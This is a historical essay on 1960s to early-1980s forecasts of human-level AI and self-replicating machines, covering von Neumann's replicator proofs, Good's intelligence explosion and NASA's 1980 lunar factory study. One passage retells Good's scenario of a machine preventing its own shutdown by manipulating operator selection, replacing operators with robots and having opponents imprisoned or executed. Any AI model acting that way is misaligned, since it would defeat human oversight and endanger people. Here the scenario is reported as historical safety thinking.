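# Forecasts of advanced AI and self-replicating machines in the early 1980s, and their effect on thinking about safety

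## What advanced AI and self-replicating machines meant around 1980

Around 1980, a number of engineers, scientists and writers expected human-level artificial intelligence (AI) and machines that build copies of themselves to arrive within a few decades. The clearest example is a summer study that NASA held in 1980. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), said that AIs could conceivably become humanity's adversaries, and that self-copying machines could become a threat whether or not they were intelligent. It added that, because of the "imminence" of both technologies, such questions were no longer merely theoretical but had "a very pragmatic aspect".

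The study ran from 23 June to 29 August 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California, with eighteen university teachers and fifteen NASA engineers. According to NASA, they spent the first two of the ten weeks hearing lectures on the state of AI from scientists at SRI International, a Californian research institute, and then split into four teams, each with a hypothetical mission to design. Three teams planned a satellite system to watch the Earth, a probe to Saturn's moon Titan, and a factory in orbit. The fourth, which gave the warning about adversaries, designed a factory on the Moon that would copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, NASA's technical summary of September 1980, lists the fourth team's members: Richard Laing, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had spent the late 1970s on the theory of self-reproducing machines; Roger Cliff and Georg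 von Tiesenhausen, both of NASA; and Robert Freitas, who also edited the final report.

The time frame described as imminent varied. The team wrote of "the next several decades". Freitas (1981), in *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*, gave the study's horizon as 25 to 50 years, or 2005 to 2030. *Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal article on the same study, examined what would make the four missions feasible by the end of the century.

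AI had no agreed definition in 1980, as NASA admitted, and "advanced AI" was even less precise. People used it for machines with common sense, learning and problem-solving comparable to a person's or better. A self-replicating system, which NASA abbreviated to SRS, is easier to define. It is a machine or set of machines that makes working copies of itself from materials or parts around it.

### What AI programs could do

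NASA's survey of the field reported that computers could prove theorems, diagnose diseases, play chess and backgammon, work out the structure of organic molecules, understand simple speech, assemble equipment with a robot hand and steer vehicles over easy ground. But each task had its own program. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes the historian Daniel Crevier as saying that the methods of the 1960s and early 1970s worked only on "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas".

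The most useful of these programs were expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field. To build one, programmers questioned a specialist for many months, encoded the answers, and added a mechanism for drawing inferences from them. A doctor using a medical system would type in a patient's symptoms. The program might ask about other symptoms, request a test, or suggest a preliminary diagnosis with a level of confidence, and it would explain its conclusion on request. Similar programs helped geologists look for minerals. Businesses were about to spend heavily on expert systems, but each one contained only the knowledge its specialist had supplied and handled new data by a method its programmers had fixed in advance.

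Muehlhauser notes that some of the first AI researchers believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding human thought. Chess programs improved, but this progress did not lead to general principles of thought.

Robots fared worse outside the laboratory than programs did outside their specialities. Shakey, a wheeled robot built in California, "could barely negotiate straight corridors", Crevier wrote, although *Life* magazine had told its readers in 1970 that it could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. Much of the difficulty was perception. According to NASA's survey, a program can tell objects apart fairly easily if a scene can contain only round or square ones, but it needs a far richer model of what it might be looking at if thousands of characteristics matter. Earl Sacerdoti of SRI, a consultant to the summer study, wrote in *Plan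 Generation and Execution For Robotics* (1980) that existing industrial robots were of limited use because flexible automation has to respond to what its sensors report. His list of unsolved research problems included dealing with time, repairing a plan midway and learning.

Everyone involved saw learning as a gap in existing AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an April 1982 conference paper on the NASA study, called the lack of machines able to form and test hypotheses a major gap. The lunar-factory team went further, conceding that researchers had "only the most rudimentary knowledge" of what common sense, intelligence and consciousness are, and even less idea of how to put them into a robot. So the people who said advanced AI was imminent knew that no existing program was a small version of it.

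### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines

By 1980 nobody had built a self-replicating factory, but John von Neumann had proved that one was logically possible. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who devised the stored-program design that most computers still follow, worked on the question from the late 1940s.

He had to answer two objections. The first was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line is more complex than the cars it makes. The second was that self-copying leads to an infinite regress. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself. That description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, which must include a description of that, and so on.

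Von Neumann's first answer was an informal sketch, now known as the kinematic model. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It can move about, it has an arm, and it carries a memory tape of instructions. Freitas and Gilbreath describe how it would work:

1. The tape tells the machine to pick up a part and test whether it is the kind it needs. If not, the machine throws the part back and tries another.
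2. When it has the right part it looks for the next one and joins the two as the tape directs.
3. It goes on in this way until it has built a second machine, complete except that its tape is blank.
4. It copies its own tape onto the blank one.
5. It switches the new machine on.

The difficulty of designing a self-reproducing machine depends on the parts it is built from. If they are too elaborate, the problem becomes trivial, because a robot could "reproduce" just by pushing a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. If the parts are single atoms, the design has too much detail to manage. Von Neumann settled on about a dozen simple kinds of parts, including girders, switches, a "muscle" that contracts, and devices that weld and cut.

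The fourth step removes the regress. The machine follows the marks on its tape as instructions when it builds, but when it copies the tape, it reproduces the marks one by one without interpreting them. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

Von Neumann set this out with a little algebra. Let A be a machine that builds whatever a tape describes, B a machine that copies any tape, and C a controller that runs A and B in turn and then attaches the copied tape to the newly built machine. Write φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X. Given φ(X), the combination A + B + C produces X + φ(X). Now choose A + B + C itself as X. The complete machine is then

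(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

and what it produces is another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). There is no circle in the argument, because the designer specifies A, B and C for any tape whatever, and only afterwards writes the particular tape that describes them.

The same scheme answers the objection about cars and assembly lines. Machine A can build something more complicated than itself if the tape is long enough, because the tape supplies the extra complexity. Von Neumann suspected that machines must reach a certain level of complexity before they can make others at least as complex as themselves, and that simpler machines can only make ones simpler still.

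The design also allows for useful work, because if the tape describes A + B + C plus a further device D, every descendant will include D. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, credits von Neumann with the idea that such a machine could serve as a general-purpose manufacturer, which is what NASA wanted on the Moon. A random change in the part of the tape that describes D passes to later generations, like a mutation. Von Neumann said little about whether a line of machines could improve through such changes.

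He wanted a proof as well as the sketch, and he set out four properties that a self-reproducing machine should have. It should be logically universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. It should be able to handle the same kinds of information, energy and materials that it consists of. It should be a universal constructor, meaning that it can make any finite machine that a fixed set of kinds of part allows, given an unlimited supply of each. The fourth property, self-reproduction, follows from the others, because the constructor is itself one of the machines that the parts allow and needs only a description of itself to make a copy.

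A model made of floating parts was too messy to analyse mathematically, so Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician, suggested a grid instead. In the version that von Neumann worked out, every square of an infinite checkerboard holds the same simple automaton, which can be in any of 29 states. Its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Nearly all the squares begin inert, and a "machine" is a pattern of active ones. The pattern extends an arm of active squares into the inert area and converts squares there, one by one, into whatever its memory specifies. To reproduce, it builds an inert duplicate of itself, copies its stored instructions into the duplicate's memory, activates the duplicate and withdraws the arm. Von Neumann showed formally that this system has all four properties, though he died before finishing the manuscript.

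The proof left most of the engineering undone. The kinematic machine is supplied with ready-made parts, but a factory on the Moon would have to make its own from rock. The grid model leaves out raw materials and energy. An object "moves" on the grid only when squares switch off in one place and on in another, and every square has to change at the same instant. Freitas and Gilbreath conceded that the grid was far from a useful guide to handling physical materials. They added that by the late 1960s researchers had largely abandoned von Neumann's programme of machine construction. Laing was among those who continued it, and he showed that a machine can reproduce without a stored description of itself by inspecting its own structure and building from what it finds.

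### Three ways to forecast a machine

The NASA team gave no forecasting method in the passage where it used the word "imminence." Forecasters of the period generally relied on a trend, expert opinion, or a project plan with dates, and these can go wrong for different reasons.

Extrapolating a trend means measuring how fast something has been improving and assuming that it will keep improving at that rate. A study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan did this in NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979). The group wrote that computers had been getting twice as good about every year by measures such as memory, size and cost. Ten doublings give a factor of 1,024, so it expected a thousandfold improvement in a decade, enough to shrink the processor and memory of a large IBM mainframe into a cube about five centimetres on a side. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. One of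 the group's own charts shows computer speed doubling every year and a half, which gives only about a hundredfold gain in a decade. A larger problem is that these curves measure hardware. To predict from them when a thinking machine will arrive, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing thought requires and assume that a lack of computing power is the main obstacle.

Experts can consider factors that a hardware trend leaves out, such as poor progress on common sense. A 1972 survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said later, according to figures reproduced by Muehlhauser. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. The spread is more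 informative than the median because people with similar knowledge differed by decades. They do not seem to have been asked how confident they were.

Some forecasts were project plans, which work backwards from a goal. NASA's *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, another chapter of the summer study's report, started from the missions that NASA might want in 2000–2010 and worked out what technology they would need. Its timetable for the satellite and Titan missions included a ground test in 1988 of software that builds its own model of the Earth's surface from satellite data, demonstrations on the Space Shuttle from 1990, a launch to Titan in 1995 and an intelligent Earth-watching system in 2000. The plan did not depend on solving the hardest problem, fully autonomous learning, which was "presently beyond the capability of AI", because automatic mapping could be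 done without it. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan announced in 1981 to build intelligent computers, was a forecast of the same sort. Such dates depend on funding, so a missed date may reflect either a budget decision or a mistake about the technology.

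## Forecasts of machine intelligence before 1980

Almost all the forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s that gave a date for machine intelligence were personal judgements by a few researchers. The ones people still quote came from three men: Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped write some of the first AI programs; Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Some of their forecasts were more cautious than the usual quotations suggest.

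### Simon and Minsky

In a 1957 talk, Simon claimed that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He said that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Muehlhauser takes the talk as a sign that Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades, but admits that Simon's meaning is unclear.

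In 1960 Simon made his most famous forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This prediction of human-level machine intelligence by 1980 was one step in an argument about jobs. He applied the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which machines take over the tasks where their lead over people is greatest, and people keep the tasks where it is smallest, even if machines could do those too. He expected people to keep doing work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem-solving that follows no set procedure and some services that depend on meeting the customer.

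For this reason, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level machine intelligence in mind. The context is inconclusive, because comparative advantage can keep people employed even when machines can do everything. But Simon also thought that by 1980 people would be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations, a modest change if machines were as capable as people.

Minsky, then 33, wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon's group agreed. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

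A third forecast, more extreme than the other two, is attributed to Minsky but may not be his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's article on Shakey, a Californian robot. Darrach reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. According to Darrach, other researchers thought the date a little wishful and commonly said they would need fifteen years.

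Minsky denied having said it. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described watching Shakey at work although nobody had demonstrated anything to him. Muehlhauser adds that Darrach misspelt the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald". But Muehlhauser could not find the text of the rebuttal, and Minsky's later account of what he believed in 1970 depends on his memory. It is safer to judge him by his statements of 1961 and 1967, which were also optimistic.

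### Good's successive dates

Unlike Simon and Minsky, Good attached odds or a margin of error to most of his dates. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which meant roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if people built one within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not.

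He reached this figure by weighing arguments for and against success, not by extrapolating a trend. He thought the main argument against was the number of nerve cells in the human cortex, which he put at about five billion. In favour, he expected electronic components to be perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years. He also argued that evolution had been "wasteful and blind", whereas engineers could choose intelligently, and that computers had already imitated intelligence with some limited success.

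Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a single year for machine intelligence, 1978. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the work must lie in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. He estimated the total cost at about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. The inference is weak on his own terms, because if evolution is wasteful and blind, the time it took is a poor guide to how hard the engineering will be.

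He warned in the same essay that he might be wrong. People might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", and that could translate languages and write poetry and music at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. But he thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no such limit.

Good gave a less precise date in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years. That was 24 years away, compared with 16 years in his 1962 forecast.

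### The intelligence explosion

Good's dates matter less today than his account of what would follow. He had described an "explosion" in 1959, but the 1965 paper has the version that later writers use. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
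3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, it should be able to improve on its own design.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Von Neumann suspected that machines need a certain complexity before they can make others as complex as themselves. In 1949 he said that above that level the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing more capable ones. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early ideas about AI as a danger, reproduces both passages.

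The fourth step is the most open to doubt. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or yields less, the machines will still get better but there will be no explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen and gave no argument about the size of successive gains. In a note to the 1962 essay, he did wonder whether a brain above a certain size might become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can grow too large to organise, although he thought there were better explanations of why people are not cleverer. An editor of the book that contained the essay added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

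Good also answered the objection that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a person. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomic, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. A science fiction story had suggested that a machine would refuse to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could improve itself by adding equipment.

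I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition makes control partly the machine's task and leaves open how people would make it docile. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

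His other proposals for keeping control were brief. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He expected artificial brains to be of little use until they neared a critical size, after which there would soon be many excellent ones. He therefore wanted more work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. In 1962 he proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

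The writer C. Maxwell Cade saw international competition as the danger. In a 1966 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* also reproduces, he argued that a government would have to either restrict the information its machine received, which would make its advice worse, or in effect hand the country over to the machine. He thought countries that handed over control would dominate the rest, so one eventually would.

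### Good's case for preparing early

In his survey *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He repeated that an ultraintelligent machine was likely within a few decades, and he called for an association to deal with the dangers. He said he raised the matter mainly because he hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed".

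Some people had suggested standing ready to switch off the machine's power. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length a passage in which Good answered them by describing how the machine might prevent this. It could recommend who should operate it and advise paying them well. It could choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace the operators with robots, so that no person had access to the switch. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

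Early in this story, the machine gives advice and uses no force, and people accept the advice because each recommendation looks reasonable. Good assumed that the machine would want to stay switched on but gave no reason why it should. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He returned to the design of an ethical machine in 1982.

He also considered what would be lost if machines replaced humanity. A society of machines might continue in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He valued such a "zombie" world at zero, which he still considered better than the negative value he assigned to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

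Good wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad", that it was not too early to consider the possibility. This is an argument from expected value. If p is the probability of the event, L the loss if it goes badly, and r the fraction of that loss that preparation would prevent, then preparing is worthwhile whenever p × r × L exceeds its cost, so a very large L can make up for a small p. The argument holds even if his predicted date passes, as long as some real chance remains. The NASA team of 1980 instead justified its questions by saying that the technology was imminent, a justification that weakens each time the expected date slips.

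The argument requires r to be more than negligible, meaning that discussion in 1970 could have made a difference to a machine whose design nobody knew. Good didn't argue for this assumption. In June 1972, ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machines with intelligence comparable to a human's, but this was a single meeting, not the association Good had asked for.

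### Doubters and the 1972 survey

Not everyone accepted the optimistic forecasts. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said he thought the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future" and might never arise, given the machines that existed and the difficulty of programming them for general problems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the field's methods in 1965. Muehlhauser read the original and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

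Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported a broader sample of opinion in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, nearly three-quarters of respondents expected human-level machine intelligence to arrive after 1992, so Good's estimate of 1994 was fairly early but not eccentric.

The survey apparently recorded no confidence levels, so someone who answered "20 to 50 years" could have been almost sure that machine intelligence would not arrive before 1992, or could have seen a one-in-four chance that it would. Good's argument depends on the chance of an early arrival, which the survey doesn't give. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question before 2005, so the NASA team had little else to consult. It is also unclear how much expert opinion on this subject is worth, since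 Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found no visible difference between the dates given by experts and by non-experts.

### The retreat of the 1970s

By the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level machine intelligence would be. Machine translation was an early disappointment. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Michie called the interpretation of language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" and illustrated the difficulty with two sentences from the researcher Terry Winograd. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one "because they feared violence" and in the other "because they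 advocated revolution". Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first and the women in the second, but a program needs a great deal of knowledge about social and political life to work this out.

Robots had a similar problem. As Michie put it, everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around a room and handling objects, after a lifetime of practice they hardly notice. These tasks therefore seem simple until somebody tries to program them.

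The American defence research agency also cut its spending on AI around 1973. In Britain, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contained a general survey of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill and replies from four other scientists, including Michie. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government relied on Lighthill's survey when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, however, dated a boom from about 1975, because promising applications kept overall funding up. The boom was largely in expert systems, and researchers were turning away from general problem-solving because it had proved so hard.

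The clearest change of view was John McCarthy's. He founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, and according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, his goal was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy still held that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that humans can. But he wrote that progress in theory had been "disappointingly slow", and that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a given time.

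McCarthy also disagreed with Good about preparing early. He thought that people could stop artificial intelligence from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. He was mainly worried that "the bad guys" would use artificial intelligence successfully. In his view there was little anyone could or should do yet about control, because the methods would have to come from a better understanding of how intelligence works.

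In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and added, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years." The latest date in this forecast was a hundred times as far away as the earliest, compared with a little over twice as far in Good's 1959 forecast. Almost nothing that happened in McCarthy's lifetime could have proved his forecast wrong, but it followed from his belief that the missing ideas might come at any time, and it allowed for a thinking machine by 1982. Minsky adopted the same attitude, and by 1981 he was quoting McCarthy's range as "four to 400 years".

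## How NASA came to plan a self-replicating lunar factory, 1972–1982

While AI researchers were growing more cautious, NASA became interested in factories that copy themselves. The idea came from Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It led to a design mainly because Robert Frosch, who headed NASA until 1981, wanted one.

### Dyson's egg machine

Dyson described self-replicating machines in a 1970 lecture, as thought experiments for the twenty-first century. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote them at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a history of the subject. In one, a machine lands on Saturn's icy moon Enceladus, copies itself from the ice and dirt, and builds small solar sailboats that carry ice to Mars until rain falls there. In another, a machine uses desert rock and sunlight to copy itself until its descendants could generate a hundred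 times as much power as the United States.

Dyson's argument for self-replicating machines was economic. Sunlight is abundant and clean, but the equipment to collect it costs too much. If the equipment builds itself, the buyer pays only for the land and the first machine. Dyson imagined a company selling developing countries an "egg machine" that would grow within a few years into a complete set of basic industries. The company would guarantee the machine only if the customer kept people out of the construction area while the machine grew.

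Dyson returned to the egg machine in London on 16 May 1972, in a lecture honouring the scientist J. D. Bernal. In the lecture, reprinted as *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* (Dyson, 2002), he assumed that "in the next century" people would learn to build machines that multiply, specialise and coordinate as skilfully as the cells of a bird. A single egg with the right program could then build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens.

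Dyson also warned that, used unwisely, the technology offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He did not describe how the disaster would happen, but he suggested strictly limiting the machines on Earth and letting them multiply on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids. He also stated, without arguing for it, that the machines' programs would always remain under human control.

The date was imprecise, since "the next century" could mean the following hundred years or the twenty-first century. The forecast also depended on biology as much as engineering. In an earlier part of the lecture, which Michael McNeil later posted to an internet discussion group, Dyson said that self-reproducing machinery should become possible once scientists completely understood how a simple many-celled organism develops. He expected that understanding within a century, and affordable space travel in about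 fifty years.

### NASA looks at machine intelligence

More immediately, NASA wanted intelligent machines because its spacecraft operated far from Earth. Ewald Heer, who managed work on autonomous systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave the example of a Mars rover in *The Role of Robots and Automation in Space* (1978). If the rover had to stop after every move and wait for instructions from Earth, it would work only 4 per cent of the time, but with adequate robot technology it should work at least 80 per cent of the time. Heer also thought that by the end of the century the Space Shuttle and its successors could lead to lunar bases that mined and processed materials.

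Heer also organised the study group that Carl Sagan chaired from June 1977 to December 1978. Its members included Marvin Minsky and the heads of two leading AI laboratories. The group concluded that NASA was 5 to 15 years behind the state of the art in computer science. NASA centres still ran batches of punched cards. The Voyager probes carried so little computer memory that planners had to abandon many scientific targets at Jupiter and its large moons. A 40-member committee that advised the agency on space technology included no computer scientists.

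The group wanted NASA to spend much more on the field, perhaps eventually approaching $100 million a year. It added that if NASA took the lead for the whole government, the agency should also study what major advances in machine intelligence would mean for individuals and society. Many of the members were university computer scientists, and they had an interest in recommending more basic research because universities would have done most of it. They were fairly cautious about space factories, though, and put construction and mining on the Moon at least a decade away.

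### The Woods Hole example

After hearing these conclusions, the NASA Advisory Council, a panel of senior scientists, engineers and writers, held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979. Frosch later described the workshop's origins as "something of a 'put up job'", because he and the council's chairman had arranged it to encourage wilder thinking at the agency. He spent most of his time there with a subgroup on telefactors, machines that people operate from a distance. The novelist James Michener often joined the subgroup.

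The subgroup started from the premise that even if rockets became fairly cheap, any large project in space would be too expensive as long as every machine had to come from Earth. Machines that could reproduce themselves from local materials would avoid this problem. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group tested the idea on an imaginary order for a million tons of solar cells, enough for satellites generating 500 gigawatts. NASA would spend about a billion dollars to land 100 tons of machinery on the Moon. Ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to fill the order, while machinery that also copied itself would take less than 20.

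The arithmetic is easy to check. A million tons in 6,000 years is about 167 tons a year. Suppose that the number of factories doubles every year, and that each factory turns out 167 tons of cells a year while it is building its copy. After n years, the total in tons is

167 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = 167 × (2ⁿ − 1).

This comes to about 680,000 tons after 12 years and 1.37 million after 13, so the order is complete during the thirteenth year. The answer hardly changes if the factories can't copy themselves and make cells at the same time. They could spend 12 years only copying themselves, which gives 4,096 factories, and then make all the cells in another year and a half.

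It changes a great deal with the replication time. If doubling takes d years, the order takes d × log₂(1 + 6,000/d) years:

| Time for the number of factories to double | Time to make a million tons of cells |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 12.6 years |
| 1.7 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 23 years |
| 5 years | 51 years |
| 10 years | 92 years |

To finish in less than 20 years, the factories must therefore double in number in less than about 1.7 years, or about a year and a half if they copy themselves first and make cells afterwards. This doubling time was an assumption, since nobody had built such a factory. Replication still far outperforms ordinary production if each doubling takes ten years, but the order then takes most of a century. The example therefore strongly supported doing research, although it was little help in predicting dates.

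Others made more optimistic assumptions. The Space Studies Institute in Princeton held workshops in 1978 and 1979 on factories that would make most of their own parts and import the rest. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* includes a plan for such a factory, which would replicate in 90 days using 7 tons of components from Earth for each new plant. After seven doublings, or about two years, total throughput would reach 300,000 tons a year.

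The Woods Hole group thought that a largely automated collection of different machines might be enough, provided the whole could grow exponentially. It recommended that NASA identify the smallest systems that could work and consider demonstrating them in a laboratory.

### Frosch's "decade or so"

Frosch made the idea public in September 1979, in a speech to the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco. He credited it to Dyson and used the same figure of 100 tons of machinery. After 20 years of reproduction, he said, the machines could make 20 billion pounds (10 million American tons) of aluminium a year. If the first factory made its own weight in aluminium each year, output would have to grow 100,000-fold over those 20 years, doubling about every 14 or 15 months.

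He believed that the technology was "presently available" and that the necessary development could take "a decade or so", until about 1990. This was much sooner than Dyson, who expected it in the next century. His main evidence was that mathematicians had proved self-replicating machines possible and that engineers were "very close to understanding" how to build them. But von Neumann's proof left out raw materials and energy, and in 1979 no engineering design existed. Five months after the speech, the magazine *Omni* reported it and said that NASA officials were privately embarrassed because the agency had no in-depth plan for such robots.

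An exchange from the spring of 1980 shows how people could underestimate the difficulty of building a self-replicating machine. *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (Bradley, 1980), which NASA later printed as an appendix to the summer study, describes a member of the Advisory Council who could not see why everyone was being so timid. The member argued that a lathe can make a lathe if someone operates it properly, and that computers could now control lathes, so one could be programmed to reproduce itself. W. E. Bradley replied that the work so far was incomplete. A programmed lathe would still need someone to supply it with metal and power, carry away and assemble the pieces, and make its motor and controlling computer.

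### How the replication team formed

NASA agreed in September 1979 to fund a study of automation the following summer. A group of 23 scientists, NASA staff and science fiction writers met at Pajaro Dunes, on the Californian coast, from 15 to 22 June 1980 to suggest ambitious goals for the study. They discussed what NASA might do with self-replicating machines over the next 25, 50 or 100 years. The mission that excited them most was a lunar factory of perhaps 100 tons, partly because hardly anyone had studied the engineering.

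The summer study began the next day, and its leaders were less keen. In NASA's official account, there were four teams from the start, one of them working on replication. Freitas and Merkle say this is wrong. In their version, there were three teams at first, and the leaders had informally decided to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial. In the third week, Frosch visited and insisted that somebody address it. Cliff, Freitas, Laing and von Tiesenhausen then left the space manufacturing team to form their own. Frosch came back two or three weeks later to press the point again.

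Freitas was one of the four and was writing more than twenty years later, so his account may be somewhat heroic. But if it is right, the lunar factory came from a request by the head of the agency and from volunteers who already believed in it, not from a broad group of experts comparing the options. The four had about seven weeks left, and three of them had published work on replicating machines before the study started.

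### Two designs for a factory

The team described its two designs in *Feasibility*, a long section of the final report. In the "unit replication" design, a complete factory builds other complete factories, while in the "unit growth" design, a small factory gets bigger.

Von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had already worked out unit replication with a colleague, W. A. Darbro. Their design has four main parts. One digs up lunar soil and turns it into bars, sheets and ingots. Another makes these into components. Some components go to a production plant, which assembles goods for people to use. The rest go to a "universal constructor", a fixed installation with mobile robots, which assembles the next factory and copies the control program into it. People can override the controls from outside at any time.

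The designers also limited growth. Each factory would build three copies and then switch permanently to making products. If it built all three at once, there would be 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). If it built them one after another, there would be 326 after nine cycles. Each factory might need gigawatts of power, as much as a large power station produces. A nuclear plant would be too heavy to bring and too hard to copy, so the design relied on solar panels covering tens of square kilometres.

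The unit growth design was Freitas's, and it was far smaller. It begins with a seed factory of 100 tons, which robots unpack on the Moon over about a year:

1. Robots put up a temporary set of solar panels and three radio beacons, so that the mobile machines can work out where they are.
2. Mining robots level the ground. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and cast it into slabs of basalt.
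3. The robots install the main computer at the centre of the platform and roof it over with solar cells.
4. Under this roof they set up the chemical plant, then the workshops that make parts and the area where robots assemble them.

The finished seed is a disc 120 metres across. The mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it, and the chemical plant extracts the elements the factory needs. The waste goes back into the inner edge of the pit, where the paving robots cover it, so the disc spreads outwards. Once the factory is big enough, it switches from growing to making products. It could also build new seeds and send them elsewhere.

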